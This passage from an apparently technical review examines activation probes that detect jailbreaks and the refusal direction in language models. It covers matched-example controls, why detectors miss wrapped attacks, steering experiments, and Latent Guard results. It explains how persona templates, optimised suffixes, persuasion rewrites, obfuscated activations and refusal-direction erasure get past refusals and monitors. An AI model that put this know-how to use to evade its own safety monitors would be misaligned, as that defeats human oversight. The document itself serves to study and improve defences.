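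A small calculation shows how the training set can produce both kinds of mistake. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, one for a sentence pattern and one for harmful content. The pattern is the stronger signal, with a value of 3 when it is present, while harmful content has a value of 1. The training set has harmful requests at (3, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A support vector machine then gives each prompt the score

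$$0.6 \times \text{pattern} + 0.2 \times \text{content} - 1$$

and flags it if the score is above zero. Most of the weight goes to the pattern because that is where the two classes are furthest apart. Now add one kind of matched example to the training data, a harmless request with the same pattern, at (3, 0). The pattern no longer separates the classes, and the score becomes

$$2 \times \text{content} - 1$$

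| Prompt | (Pattern, content) | Score without matched examples | Score with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual pattern | (3, 1) | 1.0, flagged | 1.0, flagged |
| Harmless, no pattern | (0, 0) | −1.0, passed | −1.0, passed |
| Harmless, usual pattern | (3, 0) | 0.8, flagged | −1.0, passed |
| Harmful, new pattern | (0, 1) | −0.8, passed | 1.0, flagged |

A test on the original data would contain only the first two rows, and both probes are perfect on those. On the other two rows, the probe without matched examples wrongly flags the bread request and misses a harmful request from a new dataset, although the activations contained the information it needed.

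Real activations contain many more shortcuts, and matching harmful requests with harmless ones removes only the shortcuts based on features that both share. If every request about a bomb is paired with one about bread, the probe can still learn to detect the word "bomb" rather than harm. To avoid this, it would also need examples such as a harmless question about the history of the bomb and harmful requests that never use the word.

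### What happens with matched examples

The choice of harmless prompts can change a detector's results even when the harmful prompts stay the same. *TERM* (2026) measures how widely a model spreads its attention and uses this to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In many layers, the harmful prompts in AdvBench were easier to separate from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than from harmless instructions. A detector that separates AdvBench from GSM8K may have learned only to recognize mathematics problems.

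Luo and colleagues first encoded only the harmful prompts, using base64 and two simple letter-shifting ciphers, and their classifier ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 85% to 89% of the time. A statistic based on how varied the characters were, with no language model involved, did so at least 99.7% of the time. When the researchers encoded the harmless prompts too, the classifier fell to between 50% and 52%, no better than guessing, so the first test had measured whether the text was encoded.

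Some probes still do better than guessing on matched examples. JailbreakBench pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless counterparts, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used these requests to test two probes on Vicuna-7B. The probe on a middle layer ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 93% of the time, which is hard to explain by differences between datasets. The probe on an early layer did so only 64% of the time. It scored higher, 87%, at separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it mainly detected the source or topic of a prompt.

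The middle-layer probe was also sensitive to the source, separating the two harmless collections 79% of the time. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it flagged 26 of the 100 matched harmless requests, along with 89 of the 100 harmful ones. The probe had learned something about harm, but an operator who relied on the 1% figure would have greatly underestimated the false alarms on the matched requests.

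These tests used matched examples to evaluate a detector. The evidence on training with them is less direct. Luo and colleagues took their harmful and harmless training prompts from the same dataset, BeaverTails, which removes differences between sources but does not pair the prompts. Their classifier ranked the matched JailbreakBench requests correctly 94% of the time when there was no wrapper. The training data may not fully explain this result, because simpler linear classifiers on the same readings did much worse than the chosen one when the prompts changed.

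Wang and colleagues used their rewritten requests only for testing. A more direct experiment would put some of them into the training set, labelled harmless, and repeat the tests on HarmBench and AdvBench. If the probes' performance recovered, the shortcut would have come from the data.

### From separable activations to an account of jailbreaks

A probe's accuracy at each layer depends on the dataset as well as the model, because the cues in the dataset affect how early the two classes separate. Researchers still sometimes read this accuracy as showing how the model processes an attack. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes on a mixture of harmful prompts and attacks and found that accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. It concludes that early layers capture limited semantic information and that deeper layers encode harmfulness clearly. But Wang and colleagues' first-layer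 probes scored at least 94% on their own data.

*Hiding in Plain Text* handles this problem better than most detection studies because it builds matched examples into its training data. GPT-4.1 rewrote prompts so that some pairs had the same goal in different framings and others had different goals in the same framing. The full dataset has 6,269 prompts, including added plain requests. The researchers then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into two vectors, one that is similar for prompts with the same goal and one that is similar for prompts with the same framing.

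The two vectors partly separate a prompt's goal from its framing. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vector, while the framing accounted for 18%. For the framing vector, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%. The method allows some overlap by design, since some goals and framings naturally go together.

The study's detector learns what harmless framings look like and flags prompts whose framing vector is unusual. The version that chooses the best layer for each model was 74% to 94% accurate on the study's own benchmark, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier activation detector. Probes reach 98% on easier data, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The detector may also flag harmless requests that are framed unusually, like the novelist's.

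The paper also proposes that framing works by changing the weights a model gives to several considerations. The model complies if the weighted total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a request scores 3 for usefulness and −5 for danger. With both weights at 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If a fictional framing reduces the weight on danger to 0.4, the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the model complies.

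It is plausible that a jailbreak's framing causes the model to answer, but the detection results don't test this. The labels mark attempts, so an attack the model refused counts the same as one it answered. The paper also reports that goal and framing are most visible at different layers, and suggests that models process them through distinct pathways. To test whether framing has this effect, researchers would have to change the framing vector during a run, leave the goal alone, and see whether a refusal turned into an answer.

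*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* starts with detection and then changes the model's computation. For detection, it reduces the activations at each layer to 20 components and trains a classifier on them to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers did well on all eight models, often at early layers. The paper states that separating the prompts well at a layer is not evidence that the layer causes jailbreaks. This is more careful than its conclusion that jailbreak behaviour "is rooted in identifiable internal structures".

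Jailbreak prompts were also easy to identify in three base models and an "abliterated" Llama, a chat model modified to remove its tendency to refuse. These models had little or no refusal for the prompts to overcome. The prompts mostly tell the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and a classifier can recognise that style whether or not the prompt works.

The study then used the detectors to decide which layers to skip. If a layer's classifier gave a prompt more than a 70% chance of being a jailbreak, the model ran without that layer's output. With this method, 22 of the 100 jailbreak prompts still produced harmful answers, as the earlier count of 78 true positives implies, and the model answered 94 of the 100 harmless prompts normally. When the model skipped only the attention parts of the chosen layers, 39 jailbreak prompts produced harmful answers and it answered 92 harmless prompts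 normally.

This intervention is useful because it measures what the model does after a change to its internals. The defence can disrupt many harmful answers while leaving most harmless ones intact, but that doesn't show that the skipped layers contained the cause of the jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt triggers more of the classifiers, so the model probably skips more layers on it than on a harmless prompt. Skipping enough layers can turn any answer into nonsense, and a nonsense answer to a jailbreak prompt would count among the 78 successes.

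The study compares only the two kinds of targeted skipping. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same jailbreak prompts would show whether the choice of layers matters. Running harmless prompts while skipping the layers chosen for a jailbreak would show whether the damage is specific to attacks.

The researchers used the abliterated Llama for this experiment because an ordinary chat model's own refusals would have made the effect of the defence hard to measure. This is a sensible way to evaluate a defence, but a model without refusals would probably answer the same harmful requests if asked plainly, so we can't learn from the skipped layers how a jailbreak gets past a refusal.

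## What does a missed attack reveal about the detector?

When a detector catches an attack, its signal may or may not have helped the attack succeed. A miss can be more informative. The argument has two premises:

1. The model gave a harmful answer.
2. The signal that the detector monitors was absent at the time.

So the signal was not necessary for the answer. One such case is enough to show this, just as one patient with flu but no fever shows that flu doesn't require a fever.

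A missed attack can rule out an explanation of why a jailbreak succeeds. Suppose a researcher thinks role-play prompts succeed because they produce a strong "persona" signal, which makes the model comply. If the model complies with a role-play prompt while that signal is absent, the explanation is wrong for that prompt.

A prompt that gets past a detector doesn't establish either premise by itself. The model may not have given a harmful answer, even if it didn't refuse in the usual words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. An external audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words that weren't on the list.

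When a detector misses an attack, the signal may still be present but score below the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found, as Luo and colleagues did, that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attacks can evade a wide range of activation monitors and still elicit harmful behaviour. Developers of defences, such as Cunningham and colleagues, now report both results on fixed test sets and the number of serious jailbreaks red-teamers find per thousand attempts.

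### What does not follow from a miss

Adding a third number to the toy model helps show what a missed attack leaves uncertain. Let *a* be the harmfulness signal at the last token, where the detector reads it, and *c* the harmfulness signal earlier in the prompt, at the tokens of the request. The model still refuses only when *b* is above 1.

| Prompt | State (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Detector on *a* | Detector on *b* | Detector on *c* | Model |
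|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2, 2, 2) | fires | fires | fires | refuses |
| Harmless request | (0, 0, 0) | silent | silent | silent | answers |
| Jailbreak, signal at both places | (2, 0, 2) | fires | silent | fires | answers |
| Jailbreak, signal only at the request | (0, 0, 2) | silent | silent | fires | answers |
| Jailbreak, no harmfulness signal | (0, 0, 0) | silent | silent | silent | answers |

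The detector on *a* misses both of the last two jailbreaks. In one of them, the activations still contain a strong harmfulness signal at tokens the detector doesn't read, so a miss doesn't show that the information was absent from the model.

A missed attack also doesn't show that the signal never has a causal effect. A high *b* prevents an answer, so every successful jailbreak in the table has a low *b*, and the detector on *b* misses all of them.

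Harmfulness signals can also affect refusal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a harmfulness direction from the activations at one layer substantially lowered two models' refusal rates on 200 jailbreak prompts that they would normally refuse. The rates were 94.5% and 93.0% before the removal. A signal can contribute to refusals like these and still be absent when other attacks succeed.

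A missed attack also doesn't show that the model represented the request as harmless. Some attacks may change how the model represents the request, as in the last row, but the detector on *a* gives the same reading when the harmfulness signal is still present at the request.

### Probes that miss wrapped requests

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, looked for harmfulness signals that a detector had missed in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The detector follows the design of SafeSwitch, in which a probe reads the activations at the last prompt token. If the probe fires, a second stage decides whether to refuse. Doda used SafeSwitch's own probe for Llama and trained similar ones for the other two models. The training data was plain harmful and benign prompts, with no jailbreaks.

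The test used harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, with 900 templated prompts for each model.

| Model | Plain requests detected | Wrapped requests detected | Wrapped requests missed | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 | 32.5% |
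| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 | 36.0% |

The probes detected at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop in detection of wrapped requests. A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Doda first checked whether the probes were too small. Each probe compresses the model's activations into 64 numbers before classifying them, which might discard important information. Increasing this to 1,024 numbers did not reliably improve detection. The rate rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% for Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3.

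The next question was whether the missed attacks differed from benign prompts in ways that could affect the probe at all. Doda averaged the last-token activations of the missed attacks, subtracted the average for benign training prompts, and called the resulting direction $d$. The study then measured how much of $d$ the probe could read:

$$E(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

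Here $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $d$ that can change the probe's 64 numbers. If $d$ were (3, 4) and the probe used only the first entry, $E(d)$ would be 9/25, or 36%. For the missed attacks, $E(d)$ was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. For the direction separating plain harmful prompts from benign ones, it was between 9.0% and 12.6%.

These percentages are less striking than they look. Llama's activation vector has 4,096 entries, so 64 numbers would capture about 1.6% of a random direction. The direction measured here also includes every difference between a missed attack and a benign training prompt, such as length and role-play language, and a good harmfulness probe should be insensitive to most of those. The low percentages show that the probe doesn't detect most of the difference, but they don't show that the undetected part is related to harm.

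### Earlier tokens

Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the missed prompts. Doda looked for the embedded request by searching for its exact sequence of tokens, which worked for 87 of the 250 missed prompts in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo3. In all of these cases, the probe fired on the request but not at the last token. For Llama, the highest score within the request was typically 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

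The missed attacks scored high earlier in the prompt but low at the last token, which looks like the jailbreak at (0, 0, 2) in the toy model. But harmless XSTest prompts showed nearly the same pattern in Llama, which makes the comparison less convincing. Their highest score averaged 0.998, and their last-token score averaged 0.229. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every harmless XSTest prompt. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so a high score in the middle of a prompt may not mean that the text there is harmful.

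Plain harmful requests, by contrast, scored high within the request and stayed high at the last token, averaging between 0.889 and 0.996. So the wrapper lowers the score at the last token. To show that the earlier scores reflect harm, Doda would need to put harmless requests in the same wrappers and compare the scores at the request.

Doda also tried modelling the whole sequence of tokens. The method first reduces the activations at each token to 64 components. It then fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. One was fitted to plain harmful prompts and the other to benign ones. A new prompt $z$ with $T$ tokens gets the score

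$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z)\right]$$

A high score means the sequence fits the harmful prompts better. This method caught 90% to 95% of the attacks that the probes had missed (236 of 250 for Llama, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3). It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts than the probes did, between 6% and 15%.

The sequences therefore contain enough information to separate most missed attacks from XSTest prompts, even though no jailbreak was used for training. But the method may have detected the wrappers instead of the harmful requests. Length could also contribute to the separation, because the jailbreaks are much longer than XSTest's questions, and longer XSTest prompts tended to score higher in all three models.

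Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests wrapped in the same kinds of jailbreaks. Averaged over the two groups, its error rate was between 39% and 48% in all 15 models, where guessing would give 50%. Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier, had an error rate of 25%. Latent Guard is a different detector from Doda's, but its results are a reason for caution because they show how much performance can depend on whether the test includes harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper.

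### Misses with a harmful answer

Doda's workshop paper doesn't establish that the missed attacks succeeded. The study didn't generate answers or change any activations, so its misses may include wrapped requests that the model would have refused. The results show that the probes fail on wrapped requests, but they don't establish the first premise of the argument.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) checked the answers to 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect wording with the same aim. Karne sampled eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B and used judge models to label them. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer version at least once. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

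Karne set three activation detectors to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. All but 47 of the requests led to an answer that both graders judged harmful, so each detector missed at least 212 requests that led to a harmful answer.

A looser threshold would still have missed some of these attacks. Latent Guard measures harmfulness at the end of the request. Even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, it would have missed half of the indirect requests that the model answered. The model could give these harmful answers even when the detectors' signals were not strong.

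Reading more tokens made little difference. A linear probe that used only the last token of the request missed 270, and an attention probe that could use every token missed 259. Most of Karne's misses therefore don't seem to be due to the signal being at earlier tokens, which is the explanation Doda's results suggested. But both probes were trained on the same kind of data, so a probe trained on indirect requests might still find a signal.

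### Telling the explanations apart

A detector can miss an attack for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same prompt. Each reason calls for different further tests.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The threshold is too high for the new prompts | The detector still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in the same wrappers |
| The signal is at other tokens | A probe separates matched requests there but not at the original token |
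| The signal is at the same token, in a direction the detector doesn't use | A new probe separates matched requests at that token |
| The detector relies on a cue that the attack lacks | Changing the cue, but not the aim of the request, changes the score |
| The activations no longer distinguish the request from a harmless one | Probes with enough training data fail at every layer and position |

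Reading activations at a different token position can provide a different signal as well as a stronger one. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard's method with the number of false alarms fixed to match the model's own refusals. It caught 23% of harmful prompts at the last token of the user's request and 44% at the last token before the model's reply.

Much of this improvement came from reading the model's decision to refuse. The researchers tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. A detector that responds only to the request should score the same prompts higher in both models, while the scores of one that responds to the decision should follow each model's own refusals. To distinguish these possibilities, they used a statistic that is 0 when all models share the same scores. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using the model's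 own probability of starting its reply with a refusal as the score gave 0.45.

Moving a detector may help it catch more harmful prompts without recovering the harmfulness signal it had missed. Researchers can also look beyond the prompt. *HARC* (2026) read the activations of successful jailbreaks in both the prompt and the answer. In the answer, the activations for two types of jailbreak grouped with those for plain harmful requests.

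Training a new probe at the same token can show whether the original one was using the wrong direction. Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a linear probe, training both on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples and reading both at the end of the request. On reworded prompts, Latent Guard ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 65% of the time, and the linear probe did so 81% of the time. A text classifier that used none of the models' activations reached 79%, so most of what the linear probe recovered was available from the wording alone.

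A retrained probe also needs harmless examples that match the harmful ones in wording. Karne's retraining of Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, shows why. Before retraining, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Training it on harmful requests in all three wordings raised this to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had partly learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, while the share of harmful requests caught fell to 89%.

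Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a jailbreak dataset with this kind of control. Each pair puts a harmful request and a harmless one with mostly the same words inside the same wrapper, followed by the same refusal. The 261 wrappers are 257 public templates and four encodings. A probe can't use the wrapper or the refusal to tell the two requests apart, so telling them apart would be good evidence that the activations distinguish them.

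A missed attack is harder to interpret than a detected one because the probe may just need more training examples. When Wu and Wei trained probes to detect whether a statement was true, the error fell towards a minimum as they added labels. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance-level error to that minimum, while a probe on the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. A probe trained on a few hundred jailbreaks could therefore miss a signal that a better-trained one would find.

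A probe can also successfully predict something other than harm. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attack outcomes. On a type of wrapper left out of training, it still ranked a successful attack above a failed one 87.5% of the time, but this doesn't show how the attacks worked.

Researchers can change a detector's activations to find out which cues it uses. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect and blunt versions of requests, and added it to the activations for indirect requests without changing their text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that had been answered, up from 26%. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while a random direction had no effect. The detector was therefore responding to signs of blunt wording, which harmless requests can also contain.

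To explain the attack as well as the miss, researchers need to intervene on the model that answered. For the toy model's missed jailbreak at (0, 0, 2), restoring *a* triggers the detector that reads *a* but doesn't change the answer. Restoring *b* brings back the refusal without triggering that detector. The detector therefore missed the attack because *a* was lost, while the attack succeeded because *b* was lost. A wrapper can cause both losses without either loss causing the other.

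*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out a test of this kind in a real model. It keeps the prompt the same, adds back what the wrapper changed at the tokens that open the model's reply, and checks whether refusals increase. The choice of token matters. In one comparison in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), patching around an earlier token where the refusal signal begins brought the refusal rate above 60%, while patching around the final token left it near 30%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers patched six tokens at a time, because the window ending at the final token then included the earlier one.

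### Detectors that attacks have not evaded

If a detector catches every successful attack, we can't cite a miss as evidence that its signal is unnecessary for an attack to succeed. But the signal may still have no effect on the outcome, as with *a* and *c* in the toy model.

Sometimes an attack cannot affect what the detector reads. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that add text to the start of the model's reply. This text comes after the prompt, so it doesn't change the prompt's activations. In four small models, a probe on those activations still scored harmful requests as harmful when the model answered them. Their average scores were between 0.907 and 0.981, compared with 0.044 to 0.122 for benign prompts.

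A detector may also rely on a distinction that the model learned before any refusal training, as Wang and colleagues' results on base models suggested. Probes showed the same pattern in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), ranking harmful prompts above benign ones 91% to 94% of the time in three base models and 95% to 98% in the chat models built from them.

A signal that doesn't affect refusal may even be more likely to remain after an attack. In the toy model, an attacker who only wants an answer has to lower *b* but has no reason to change *c*, because *c* doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. A detector that reads *c* can therefore keep catching these prompts unless attackers are also trying to evade it.

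## Does the model act on the signal the detector reads?

The best-known test of whether a model acts on a signal in its activations looked at refusal. Researchers could use a single direction both to detect refusal and to control it, which encouraged the field to expect the same for other behaviours.

### A direction that reads and controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested their difference-of-averages direction in two ways. One was to add the direction, as in the yoga example. The other was to erase it from the residual stream. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, erasing it replaces the activations $h$ with

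$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat v$ is (0, 1), removing the part of $h$ along $\hat v$ leaves (3, 0).

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal requires it. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions, which suggests that it is enough to cause a refusal. The researchers also found that adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker optimises and appends to a request as a jailbreak, suppress the direction as it passes through the model.

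Later work supports the result but suggests that the direction is not unique. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared single directions with combinations of up to five in a Llama and a Qwen model. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction gave nearly all the control, but several different directions worked about equally well. These directions did not reliably stop the models from refusing when instructed to refuse every request. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that adding any of its 11 directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

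The 2024 result doesn't show that the direction is the model's representation of harm, even though the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts and also controls refusal. As in the toy model, subtracting the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, so the direction could reflect either. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier researchers often assumed it represented harm, and took erasing it to mean that the model now treated the request as harmless.

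### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. One of the harmless requests was "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about trading that Llama 3 declined to answer. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

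The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the instruction and mark where the model's reply begins. Both tokens can draw on the whole request, but the template strongly affects refusal. When the researchers removed these markers, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

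At each place and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_{\text{harmful}}$) and of harmless requests that it answered ($\mu_{\text{harmless}}$). They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive score means that a prompt resembles the refused harmful requests more than the answered harmless ones. For the mismatched prompts, but not for ordinary ones, the score also shows whether the resemblance comes from harm or from refusal.

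| Prompt | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The activations group prompts mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by whether the model refuses them at the end of the template, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appears only in the later layers. These are averages, and individual prompts can differ. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

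They computed a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine between the refusal direction and the activations of new prompts was 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered.

### Steering the two signals separately

A model can act on its harmfulness signal. With the best choice of layer, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. However, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the signal alone is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal.

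Both directions lead to refusals, so this test can't show whether they do different things. The researchers therefore designed a reply-inversion task. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "No", which normally goes with refusal, now meant that the request was harmless.

| Request | Steering | Reply |
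|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The results in the table are for Qwen2. Llama 3 behaved similarly, as did Qwen2 when the researchers worded the question differently.

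Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's reply to a direct question about harm, and the change goes against the usual link between harm and words of refusal. This is good evidence that the direction affects how the model judges a request.

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is itself a word of refusal, so steering towards refusal might make "No" more likely and hide any change in the judgement. Steering a harmless request away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly", which fits this reading, since there is no reason for that steering to make the request seem more harmful. The comparison was also uneven. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone.

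A model also has more than one harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category of harm in Qwen2 and tried to make hateful and violent requests seem harmless to the model. Subtracting the direction for that category changed every reply to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed 32% of the replies, and subtracting the average over all categories changed 52%. A detector that uses one averaged direction may therefore work much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

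The refusal directions for these categories were much more alike. That is compatible with the results of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found 11 distinct refusal directions but also covered refusals of unclear requests and of tasks the model can't do. Its directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for these other refusals.

### What happens to the two signals in a jailbreak

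Zhao and colleagues then averaged the scores over all layers to give each prompt one reading for harmfulness and one for refusal. They compared three types of jailbreak:

- optimised suffixes;
- templates, which put the request inside a longer text, for example one that gives the model a crude comic persona;
- persuasion, which rewrites the request with a justification, for example by presenting a plan to hack a government database as a cybersecurity exercise.

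With suffixes and templates, the refusal reading was generally negative, while the harmfulness reading stayed high for some prompts. Some persuasion prompts lowered the harmfulness reading below zero too.

Latent Guard uses the harmfulness reading as a detector, flagging a prompt if the reading is above zero. Setting it up takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts it classified correctly, with the figures for Llama Guard 3, the separate text classifier, in brackets.

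| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix attacks | 100.0 (100.0) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (97.8) |
| Successful template attacks | 100.0 (76.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Successful persuasion attacks | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |

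Latent Guard caught far more persuasion attacks than Llama Guard, but on Llama 2 it missed more than half of them. On Qwen2, it missed almost half of the template attacks, while Llama Guard missed fewer than one in ten. Latent Guard also missed over 40% of the plain harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered.

Latent Guard flags a prompt when its harmfulness reading is positive, so these figures also show how often the reading stayed positive when an attack succeeded. It was positive for every successful template attack on Llama 2 but for only about half of those on Qwen2. The same type of attack may therefore leave the harmfulness signal intact in one model and lower it in another. The exact shares depend on the threshold, and the researchers say zero may not be the right one.

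The attack rows contain only harmful requests, so Latent Guard could have flagged some of them because of the wrapper rather than the request. Mishra and colleagues' results make this plausible. Latent Guard also did badly on text from new sources. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe messages. On a set of sexual content that OpenAI uses to test moderation, the Qwen2 version caught 22%. Adding a few examples of the same kind to its harmful average raised this to 94%, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect this content.

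### Why a correct flag leaves the cause open

Suppose Latent Guard correctly flags a suffix attack that Llama 2 answers. The model refused the plain request, which produced the same signal, so something else must explain the answer. The template tokens may have failed to pick up the harmfulness signal, or they may have picked it up while the suffix pushed harder toward answering. Or a refusal signal may have formed, but the reply opened with agreement anyway. Latent Guard gives the same flag in all three cases.

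Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the end of the template draws on the end of the instruction. They conclude that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal. Their steering experiments make this plausible, but on jailbroken prompts they only read the model's activations. They didn't restore the refusal signal in a jailbroken prompt to see whether the model would then refuse.

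In a fine-tuning experiment from the same study, researchers trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harmfulness reading for those requests hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag them. Training can evidently weaken the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal, and developers have also tried to strengthen it.

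The study tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its researchers call it an existence proof and say harmfulness and refusal may overlap more in other models.

### How much evidence a probe needs

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined a similar gap in political censorship. It didn't test jailbreaks, but its controls apply to any probe. Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned link between a topic a model can recognise and a way of responding, such as refusing, answering or repeating propaganda. Frank inferred routing from the models' behaviour, and the term doesn't refer to a part that anyone has located.

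Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and 24 matching questions on other subjects. In all nine models tested, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly at every layer Frank checked.

Frank then trained the same kind of probe to separate questions about food from questions about technology, and it was perfect again. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random, the probe in Qwen3-8B still matched every label from the third layer onwards.

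The probe got a perfect score because it had far more weights than examples. It takes 4,096 numbers from this model for each prompt, so it can adjust 4,096 weights to match 48 labels. Two prompts with two numbers each show the same effect. If their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights (1, −1) give the first prompt a positive score and the second a negative one. If we swap the labels, the weights (−1, 1) fit just as well. The perfect score therefore gives no information about the prompts.

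To get an informative score, Frank trained the probe on five of the six political topics and tested it on the remaining one. With true labels, average accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% across the eight models tested this way. With shuffled labels, probes did no better than guessing on unseen questions. The models seem to have a general representation of political sensitivity, but each test used only two to eight questions, and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Across a range of layers fixed in advance, accuracy in one model, GLM-4, fell from 95% to 79%.

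Frank proposes four levels of evidence for claims based on probes:

1. The probe separates the examples it was trained on.
2. It also works on a category left out of training.
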